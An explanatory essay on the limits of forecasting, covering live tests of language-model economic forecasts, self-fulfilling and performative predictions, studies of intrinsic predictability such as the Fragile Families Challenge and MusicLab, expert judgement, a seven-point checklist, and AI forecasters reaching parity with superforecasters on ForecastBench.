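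The safest test is to ask for estimates before anyone knows the answer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had four language models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official figures came out (*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, 2026). They scored how well the estimates would have predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 matches the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three models did somewhat worse. The researchers checked whether the models had copied the consensus and found no evidence of it.

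The models tended to beat the consensus on production and housing but did worse on inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second measure of inflation accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. When Zhao and colleagues simulated hourly bets on the estimates, several models made money on GDP. This is weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests, because 1,423 of GPT-5's bets were on a single GDP figure.

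In July and August 2026 the researchers compared different ways of using another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its own, the model departed too far from the consensus and got the direction of the surprise right only 38% of the time, scoring −0.080. A team of agents using the same model, one of which checked the others' work, stayed closer to the consensus and got the direction right 54% of the time. The team scored 0.020, slightly better than the consensus.

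These live tests used models older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better. But the tests cover figures due within weeks or a few months, which human economists can also forecast with some skill, so they don't show whether a language model can foresee a recession a year ahead. The United States has not had a recession since 2020, so a model that had forecast growth every year since then would have a perfect record.

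## What happens when people react to a forecast?

A forecast can't change a hurricane's path, but a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure. Banks lend out much of the money they take in, so even a sound one can't repay all its depositors at once. It will fail if enough of them hear the forecast and rush to withdraw their savings.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was an imaginary bank ruined by a false rumour, which he contrasted with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on predictions of its return. A self-defeating forecast changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. If a traffic service predicts a clear road, for example, drivers may switch to it and cause a jam.

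These reactions make a forecaster's record harder to interpret. Merton warned that a false prophet will cite the outcome as proof that he was right all along, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. A warning that persuades people to prevent a disaster can also look like a mistake.

Whether people act in line with a forecast or against it depends largely on whether they want to do what others do. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people "trackers" when they copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" when they do the opposite, as drivers do to avoid a jam.

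### Can a public forecast still come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to forecasts made reliable economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, and a paper on election forecasts by Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can allow for those reactions in advance.

Suppose that a traffic service announces a probability *p* of a jam on a main road every morning. If it announces zero, the chance of a jam is 80%. The higher the announced probability, the more drivers avoid the road, so that

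true chance of a jam = 0.8 − 0.6*p*.

If the service announces 80%, the chance falls to 32%, and the forecast is badly wrong. An announced probability *p* is right only if it equals the resulting chance, 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which happens only when *p* is 0.5. If the service announces 50%, enough drivers stay away to make the chance exactly 50%.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on forecasts that affect their own outcomes, explains the general argument with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis shows the announced probability of an event, and the vertical axis shows the event's chance after people react to the announcement. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of people's reactions starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks,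 it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

The argument requires the reaction to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast can't cause a sudden jump in the outcome. Suppose instead that the police divert traffic whenever the announced chance of a jam is at least 50%, and that a jam happens only if they don't divert it, and always happens then. The road will be clear after any forecast of 50% or more and jammed after any lower one, so no single probability is correct.

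Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can achieve a form of calibration by choosing at random between different forecasts, even when a small change in the forecast sharply changes how people react. In the police example, the service could announce 49% on a randomly chosen half of the days and 51% on the rest. Jams would follow half of these forecasts, so the service would look well calibrated if both were counted as about 50%. But the forecasts would predict jams no better than the base rate, and anyone who separated them would find a jam after every 49% and none after any 51%.

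Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how much they trust the forecast. If drivers lost trust in the traffic service and reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would rise from 50% to about 62%. Using a more general model of an economy, Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

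### Learning from repeated mistakes

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can try to learn from experience. Suppose the traffic service starts by announcing 80%, observes how often jams occur, and announces that frequency in the next period. If each period is long enough to average out luck, its forecasts will be 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and 48%, and will continue to approach 50%. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction.

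If drivers react twice as strongly, the chance of a jam is 0.8 − 1.2*p*, or zero where the formula gives a negative number. A forecast of about 36% would come true. But if the service starts at 40%, its next forecasts are 32%, 42%, 30% and 44%, and the swings keep growing until the forecast alternates between 80% and zero. Each correction multiplies the size of the error by 1.2, and whenever this multiplier is above 1, repeated correction moves the forecast away from the right answer.

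Smaller corrections can solve the problem. If the service starts at 40% and moves halfway towards the observed 32%, it reaches 36% in one step.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this reasoning to machine learning. Suppose a company trains a model on past data and uses its predictions to make decisions. Those decisions change people's behaviour, and the company retrains the model on the resulting data. The model is "performatively stable" if this retraining would leave it unchanged. The 50% traffic forecast is a simple example.

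Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ* ÷ *β*.

Here *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *γ* measures how sharply the penalty for errors curves around its lowest point, and *β* measures how quickly the slope of that penalty changes when the data or the model change. For a single probability with a squared-error penalty, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the rule requires the size of the reaction to be below 1, as in the traffic example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that keep updating a model as data arrive also lead to stability.

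### Accurate forecasts and bad outcomes

A stable forecast can be accurate and still be bad for the people it concerns. Suppose a bank's depositors leave their money in if they hear that its chance of failing is 10% or less, and the bank then fails in 2% of cases. If they hear 30% or more, most of them withdraw their money, and it fails in 95% of cases. A forecast of 2% would be accurate, and so would a forecast of 95%. Data collected after either one would confirm it, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. The forecaster can't use past accuracy to decide which of the two to publish.

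The traffic service has the opposite problem. If it announces a 50% chance of a jam, its expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for guessing a coin flip. If it kept its forecast private, drivers would face an 80% chance of a jam, and a forecast of 80% would have an expected score of 0.16. The public forecast scores worse even though it leads to far fewer jams.

Feedback can also reward a forecaster for exaggerating. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose a risky borrower's chance of default is 0.6 + 0.2*p* when the bank's model predicts *p*. A prediction of 75% is accurate and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. If the model predicts 83%, the chance of default rises only to 77%, so the prediction is too high, yet the score improves to 0.183. Brier scores normally reward honesty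 because the forecast doesn't affect how uncertain the event is. Here the exaggerated prediction makes default more certain, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from "steering", in which the forecaster improves the score by changing the world to suit the forecast.

### Government policy and market prices

Governments face a related problem when they use past patterns to choose new policies. The economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticised the large statistical models that many governments relied on. In these models, a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. But if a government deliberately keeps inflation high, workers and firms will come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, so the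 gain in employment won't last.

In what is now called the Lucas critique, Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy also changes the patterns in the data. For example, households might usually spend 80 cents of each extra dollar they earn because most pay rises are permanent. A model based on those years would predict the same response to a one-off tax rebate, but households that know the money won't come again may save most of it. Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, but objected that accuracy under the old policy is no evidence of accuracy under a new one.

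In financial markets, people have a direct incentive to act on forecasts. If traders are convinced that a share now worth $100 will be worth $110 next week, they will buy it today until the price is close to $110. The price forecast may be right, but the rise happens before most people can profit from it. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so only news should move them much, and nobody can predict news.

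Fortune (2012) describes an early version of a study by the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, who examined 82 characteristics of shares that academic papers had used to predict returns. After the papers were published, the patterns weakened by about 35%, so a strategy that had earned an extra 1% a month would have earned about 0.65%. McLean attributes the decline to investors who read the papers and traded on them. The decline was especially large among shares that are easy to trade, which supports his explanation. However, some of the original patterns may have been partly luck and would have weakened anyway. In either case, a published pattern is likely to be less profitable than its past record suggests.

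### Do election forecasts change elections?

Voters might stay at home if a forecast convinces them the result is certain. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote and others saw the equivalent chance of winning. People who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a vote share of 64.6%, a landslide. About 9% of those who saw only a chance of winning seem to have mistaken it for a vote share.

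The second experiment was a game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, players joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. The share of players who voted fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast moved from even odds to 70–30, and by 6.9 points at 90–10. Differences in the expected vote share had no detectable effect.

The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the first experiment showed people to be underconfident, not overconfident. The data support both readings. People who saw the 87% forecast put the candidate's chance of winning at only 70%, but they greatly overestimated the margin. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and agreed that probabilities lead people to overestimate the margin. He concluded "I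 just don't know" about whether this could swing an election.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study which found that releasing exit polls before French overseas territories voted lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points. Exit polls leave little doubt about the winner, though, so a 70% forecast would probably have a much smaller effect. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed American voters polls that suggested either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed what people expected but not whether they voted. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) found that such messages did raise turnout.

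Even if forecasts do reduce turnout, they change the result only if they affect one side more than the other. Suppose a candidate leads the polls by 51% to 49%, which gives about a 70% chance of winning if the typical polling error is 2 points. Suppose also that 60% of each side's supporters normally vote. If the forecast reduces turnout by 3.4 points on both sides, the result is still 51–49. If it affects only the leader's supporters, the leader's share falls to about 49.5%, and the predicted winner loses. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because Democrats were more likely to see them. But in their game, players on the leading and trailing teams reacted in much the same way.

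Forecasts may also change whom people vote for. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe a "bandwagon effect", in which voters move towards the leading party, and an "underdog effect", in which they move towards a trailing party. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is, and the two could partly cancel out.

### Epidemic forecasts

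People often want an epidemic forecast to prove wrong because they acted on it. Suppose that 1,000 people are infected and each infects 1.5 others on average. The fifth round of infection will have about 7,600 new cases. If a forecast of that rise persuades people to cut their contacts by 40%, each case leads to only 0.9 others, and the fifth round has about 590 new cases. The forecast would then be nearly 13 times the actual number, even if the forecaster had understood the disease perfectly.

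Epidemiologists can avoid part of this problem by stating a condition, such as "if people do not change their behaviour". But if their behaviour does change, nobody can check the forecast directly. It is hard to measure how much of the change the forecast caused, because people also hear about full hospitals and sick neighbours and might have become more careful without the forecast.

### When millions of people use similar AI forecasters

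Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which can't change events because the people concerned never hear them. This distinction is less clear with AI forecasters. If one depositor asks whether a bank is safe, the answer will hardly affect the bank, but if a million depositors ask and get nearly the same answer, it could affect the bank as much as a public announcement would, even though nobody published one or allowed for the reaction.

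How much this will matter is still mostly conjecture. In the traffic example, doubling drivers' reactions produced swings that kept growing instead of corrections that settled down. The same could happen if many more people followed the same AI forecaster. It would be less likely if different systems gave different answers, or if their developers accounted for users' reactions.

Westwood and colleagues recount that on the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Around the same time, the odds of that outcome on the prediction market PredictIt also rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders may have copied the faulty forecast, or they may have misread the same early counts themselves.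 If they did copy it, the market odds were not an independent check on the forecast. Users who compare several AI forecasters could likewise mistake agreement for independent confirmation if all the systems rely on the same source.

In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster studied players who repeatedly choose their best action using the same public, calibrated forecast. Over time, the players' behaviour approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. This is only partly reassuring, because a bank run is also an equilibrium. When everyone else is withdrawing their money, it makes sense to do the same. Real users also may not behave like these players.

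A company whose AI system advised most people in a market could gain considerable influence over it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. In the bank example, the company could in effect decide whether the bank survived, because either forecast would come true.

Feedback could also reach the models through their training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects the theory of stable retraining to language models trained on text generated by other models. Earlier researchers had found that repeated training on such text can cause model collapse, in which a model loses rare kinds of content or gets worse in other ways. If AI forecasts spread through news articles and later models were trained on those articles, the models' forecasts might converge without any new evidence about the world.

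A forecast can change the outcome even if only one person reacts to it. In one of Merton's examples, a student convinced of failing an exam spends more time worrying than studying, and then does badly. Someone who asks an AI forecaster about their own exam, business or marriage can often affect the outcome, so a discouraging answer could help cause the failure it predicts, or prompt the person to prevent it.

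## How can you tell in advance that a question is hard to predict?

Past scores show how well people have predicted something, but not how much better anyone could do. Researchers have tried to estimate the upper limit on accuracy by running open competitions, letting the same events unfold several times, simulating events on a computer, and measuring how disorderly past data are. Someone with a question for an AI forecaster can rarely do any of this, but the results, together with research on when experts deserve trust, suggest checks that take only a few minutes.

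### A competition to predict children's lives

When one researcher's forecasts fail, the method may be to blame. That explanation is less likely when many teams fail using different methods on the same data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, based on a long-running study of American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. From the child's birth to age nine, researchers had interviewed the parents, visited the homes, tested the children and surveyed their teachers. The teams received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

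The teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had joined a job-training programme. The organisers released the results for half the families for the teams to train their models on, and kept back the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid forecasts.

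The organisers measured skill against a baseline that predicted the training average for every family. The best forecasts had a skill of about 23% for material hardship, 19% for grades and 3 to 6% for the other four outcomes. Because this measure uses squared errors, a skill of 19% means that the typical error shrank by only 10% (√0.81 = 0.9). A simple formula did almost as well, and beat many of the teams, with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from age nine.

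A real forecaster making predictions when the children were nine would have had a harder task than the teams, because the teams could learn from thousands of known results at age 15 that nobody would have had yet.

The teams' forecasts were far closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Because the forecasts shared errors, combining them improved accuracy little. All the teams did well on many of the children and badly on the same few, who tended to have unusually high or low grades.

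The skill scores are a poor guide to which of the six outcomes is most predictable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction and 21% of caregivers had lost a job, and notes that such differences make the scores hard to compare.

### Why a failed competition does not prove a ceiling

The results show that someone with these data can predict grades with a skill of at least 19%, but not how much more skill is possible. Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the challenge, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

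Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for an answer by interviewing 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many whose child had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. They divide the squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Suppose a group of children give identical answers to every survey question, but half of them later average 2.5 at school and half 3.5, on a scale from 1 to 4. The best forecast for each child is 3.0, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. This is the irreducible error, because no method can use identical answers to tell the children apart. A model that predicts 2.8 instead adds a learning error of 0.2², or 0.04.

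Some of what the families described happened after the survey data ended. A girl the researchers call Bella lost her father, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. For one term, a boy called Charles took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, but the model had predicted 3.15.

In other cases, the survey didn't record something that already existed. Lola scored 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents later gave her and her mother a home. Hennessey scored almost 1.5 points below her predicted score. On the survey, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant answer available, but their relationship included physical fights and calls to the police.

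Stories like these are easier to construct once the outcome is known. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up, so the interviews can't prove what caused any one outcome. They do show that some of the relevant events happened after the survey ended, so it could not have recorded them, whatever it asked.

More data would not necessarily have solved the problem. Data on more families reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. Asking each family more questions reduces the irreducible error but also gives a model more possible patterns to choose from. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and a model used them only singly and in pairs, it would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. The teams had 2,121 children to learn from. The interviews also didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have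 made the forecasts much better.

Error is irreducible only for a given set of information, and a new kind of information can reduce it. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, by contrast, the best model used basic social and demographic facts to predict how long individuals would live. It had a skill of only 1.3%, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. A doctor with a patient's test results could do much better in some cases.

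When the teams in a competition fail to predict an outcome, that is evidence against a confident forecast of it. For example, 160 teams could not accurately predict how children would do at school from survey data. That is a reason to doubt an AI forecaster that has only similar facts about a nine-year-old and is nearly certain the child will do badly.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

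A competition tests forecasts against only one version of events. To measure the role of luck directly, researchers would have to repeat the same events several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Across two experiments, they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could hear, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

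Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

A song's share of the downloads varied across the eight worlds, whereas the same songs should have become hits in all of them if quality alone decided success. The share varied more than it did between random groups of people who had chosen independently, so differences in the listeners' tastes don't explain all of the variation. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did very badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

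In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In the second, people who could see the download counts also saw the most popular songs at the top of the list. The gap between hits and flops then grew, and so did the differences between worlds.

Repeated runs make it possible to calculate a ceiling. Suppose that song A gets 100 downloads in one world and 300 in another, while song B gets 300 and 500. The best forecasts anyone can make beforehand are the songs' averages, 200 and 400, which are always wrong by 100. Their average squared error is 10,000. The baseline, which forecasts 300 for both songs, has an average squared error of 20,000. The ceiling is therefore

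1 − (10,000 ÷ 20,000) = 50%.

Unlike the competition, this experiment gives evidence of a limit that better knowledge of the songs could not remove. It is less clear how well the result applies to the real music business. Salganik and colleagues expect marketing, reviews and media attention to make social influence stronger there, and hits even harder to predict. But record companies know which artists already have fans, which could make hits easier to predict, whereas the listeners in the experiment knew none of the bands. The method's main limitation is that it can be used for few questions. Researchers cannot hold the same election eight times, for example, and outside artificial settings such as games, they have to rerun events in a simulation.

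### Simulating how posts spread

Weather services run an ensemble to tell in advance when the weather will be hard to predict. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, used the same idea to study how posts spread on Twitter. They first tried to predict how many times people would share each of 852 million real posts containing links, all from February 2015, using only information available before the post appeared. Their best model had a skill of 48%, nearly all of which came from how widely the same user's earlier posts had spread. Models that used only information about the content had a skill below 5%.

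To find out whether the remaining 52% was luck or ignorance, Martin and colleagues simulated how posts spread through an artificial network of 7 million users. Each person who shared a post passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability, the post's infectiousness. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for every combination of starting user and infectiousness, 8 billion in all. The 1,000 runs for each combination had identical starting conditions, so only chance could make their results differ.

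The ceiling fell from 93% when all posts were equally infectious to 60% when infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, even though the imaginary forecaster knew each post's infectiousness exactly. This is probably because variation produces some very infectious posts, whose spread can be huge or modest depending on luck.

Small gaps in knowledge also lowered the ceiling. In another version, the forecaster had only an estimate of how infectious the posts were. The ceiling was about 80% when the typical error in that estimate was 20%, and below 60% when the error was 30%. A real forecaster, who has to guess a post's appeal from its wording and author, would probably make larger errors.

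These ceilings apply to Twitter only as far as the simulated network resembles it. Martin and colleagues call their model a dramatic simplification, since it leaves out, among other things, close-knit groups and people's limited attention. A simulation's ceiling will be too high if it leaves out a source of chance, and too low if it leaves out a regularity forecasters could use. The first error is the objection to using GraphCast to argue that weather is predictable a month ahead. The simulation makes it plausible that much of the 52% was luck, but it can't give the exact share.

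### Measuring disorder in past data

Researchers can look for order in a long series of measurements without choosing a forecasting method. One measure is permutation entropy, which shows how evenly the possible patterns of rising and falling occur in the series. Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series* with eight population counts: 6, 9, 11, 6, 8, 13, 5 and 3.

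1. Take every run of three neighbouring values. There are six: 6–9–11, 9–11–6, 11–6–8, 6–8–13, 8–13–5 and 13–5–3.
2. Sort the runs by pattern. Three different values can come in six orders. Here two runs rise throughout, two rise and then drop below their starting point, one drops and partly recovers, and one falls throughout. The other two orders never occur.
3. Write down each pattern's share *p* of the runs: 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Multiply each share by log₂ *p*, add the results and change the sign. This gives 1.92.
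4. Divide by log₂ 6, or 2.58, which is the value when all six patterns are equally common. The result is 0.74.

A series that always rises has an entropy of 0, and a long series of random numbers has an entropy close to 1. Subtracting the entropy from 1 gives a rough estimate of how predictable the series is, which is 0.26 in this example. Eight values are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Pennekamp and colleagues say that the method rarely works with fewer than 30.

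One study tested entropy, a measure of disorder, on 461 records of plant and animal populations, using the first two-thirds of each record to forecast the rest. More disordered records had larger forecast errors, but entropy accounted for only 21% of the variation in those errors, so it is a weak guide for any single record. It may be more useful for spotting a forecasting method that doesn't suit the data, as Garland, James and Bradley (2014) suggest in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, which compared entropy with the accuracy of four methods. If a series is orderly but the forecasts are bad, a better method probably exists.

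Entropy can also be far too high or far too low. A population that alternates between large one year and small the next is easy to predict. But if a researcher compares only every second year, the values are nearly equal, tiny measurement errors decide their order, and the entropy comes out close to 1. An entropy that is too low is more dangerous. Ten years of steady economic growth contain only rising patterns, so their entropy is 0 even if a recession begins the next year.

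The measure also excludes any information outside the series. For example, a list of wet and dry days may look disordered even when a satellite picture shows tomorrow's rain approaching.

Predictability can also change over time within one series. Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, calculated the entropy of measles cases in Texas before the first vaccine, in year-long windows. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that the entropy varied widely and that in some periods the case numbers looked almost random. A single answer to whether measles is predictable would have been wrong for part of that record.

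### When experience makes judgement reliable

Many questions have no long data series or simulation behind them, only the judgement of someone who claims to know the subject. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of such judgement. Kahneman studied how intuition misleads people, while Klein studied people who rely on it under pressure, such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities through practice and prompt feedback.

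Learning to predict well requires both regular patterns and timely feedback. A roulette player learns the result of every bet within a minute, but a fair wheel has no pattern to learn. Someone who forecasts 25 years ahead may be studying something quite regular, but will retire before finding out how most of the forecasts turned out. A weather forecaster has regular patterns to learn from and finds out the result the next day. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but develops only under particular conditions.

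Kahneman and Klein also concluded that a person's confidence in a judgment is not a reliable sign of its accuracy. A roulette player may feel as sure about a prediction as a meteorologist does. For the same reason, a fluent and detailed explanation from an AI forecaster can't replace evidence that the subject has regularities and that the forecaster has learned them.

### Experts and long horizons

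The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for many years and published the main results in 2005. According to *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, specialists in that project struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock and his colleagues reject the common summary that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew from one year to five, but how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the subject. The project had no results on whether anyone could forecast more than five years ahead.

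The 2024 study examined long-range forecasts that Tetlock had collected. In 1988 and 1997, he asked some forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. All the answers were known by 2022. Specialists predicted more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports the chance that a forecaster rated a case that happened as more likely than one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Specialists reached 97% and generalists 89% in forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. Even the five-year forecasts about borders reached only 86%.

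These figures are impressive for such a long horizon, but they have limits. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, and they acknowledge that some comparisons were easy, such as whether Pakistan or Ireland was more likely to build a nuclear bomb. The measure also tests only whether forecasters ranked the cases correctly, so someone who gave every country a probability five times too high could still score 100%. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers present the study mainly as a reason to do better ones.

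They also checked how much the results depended on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A 25-year record covers a single run of events, so it is far weaker evidence than eight parallel worlds would be.

A user can check whether an AI forecaster's long-range forecasts are consistent without waiting to see what happens. A small constant risk accumulates over time, as with the once-a-century earthquake. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, not the 1% found by averaging the yearly risks or the 100% found by adding them. The user can ask for the risk of an event over five years and, in a separate conversation, over 25. If the first answer is 10%, a constant risk implies 41% for the second, because the chance of escaping the event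 in all five five-year periods is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An answer of 12% needs a good reason, such as a danger that will soon pass. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, though consistent answers may be wrong too.

### Seven checks

The following checks put these findings together with the causes described in the earlier sections.

- A scored record at this horizon. Good forecasts for tomorrow are no evidence about next year. Old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score at all, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found.
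- A beaten baseline. The record should be better than the base rate, "no change", or a simple formula like the one that almost matched 160 teams.
- Many comparable cases. *As good as it gets* cites an old rule that a predictable result must have "recurred consistently under a known range of different conditions". The cases also have to be separate. Someone who forecasts every month whether a recession will start within a year makes 120 forecasts in a decade, but they cover only about ten separate years.
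- An observable present state. Somebody must be able to measure the things that will decide the outcome, and early enough to use them.
- No strong reaction to the forecast. If people will act on it, the forecaster needs to know how.
- Bounded extremes. Where a few huge cases dominate, as with earthquakes, a long quiet record can give a false idea of the average.
- No sign of regime change. A new law, technology or type of voter may mean that past scores no longer apply.

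The table applies the checks to five questions. "Yes" means the question passes. The rain column is for a country with good weather observations, and the earthquake column is for a region with no recent large earthquake.

| Check | Rain tomorrow | Election next week | Large earthquake this year | Recession within a year | New song becomes a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored record | Yes | Yes for single races, little for national control | Little | Yes | Little |
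| Beaten baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Barely, if at all | Somewhat |
| Many comparable cases | Yes | Yes for single races | No | No | Yes |
| Observable present state | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly, and late | No |
| No strong reaction | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Bounded extremes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| No sign of regime change | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |

One failed check can be enough to make a question hard to predict, so the number of passed checks is a poor guide. Earthquakes, for example, don't react to forecasts, but they are still hard to predict because seismologists can't measure the stress on the fault. The first two checks deserve the most weight. If a forecaster has beaten a good baseline at this horizon over many separate cases, the subject is predictable to that extent, whatever the other checks suggest. Without such a record, the other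 five checks are the best evidence, and a clear failure on any of them is a reason to stay close to the base rate.

A widely read forecast that a song will be a hit could help make it one. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers ran an online music market with 12,207 participants and reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

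The answers in the table also depend on when the forecast is made. Martin and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before an event begins from "peeking", in which the forecaster waits for the first results. For example, a film's opening weekend is a very good guide to its total earnings. Peeking works because things that are popular early tend to stay popular, whatever their quality. An AI forecaster that finds a song's first-week sales online may predict its success quite well, but this doesn't show that it could have done so before the song's release.

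## How well do AI forecasters do on different subjects?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate, averaged over many subjects, as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few weeks or months. Scores for single subjects are much harder to interpret, because they are based on few questions and depend on how difficult the researchers made them.

### Parity with superforecasters

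ForecastBench, an ongoing test, uses yes-or-no questions to compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

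The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information on each, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability.

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The data don't show a difference, but they can't rule out a small one. The Institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

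Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round are "dataset questions", which a computer generates from records such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first from a named developer to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers this the more important result because market questions often concern one-off events, whereas looking up large amounts of data helps with dataset questions.

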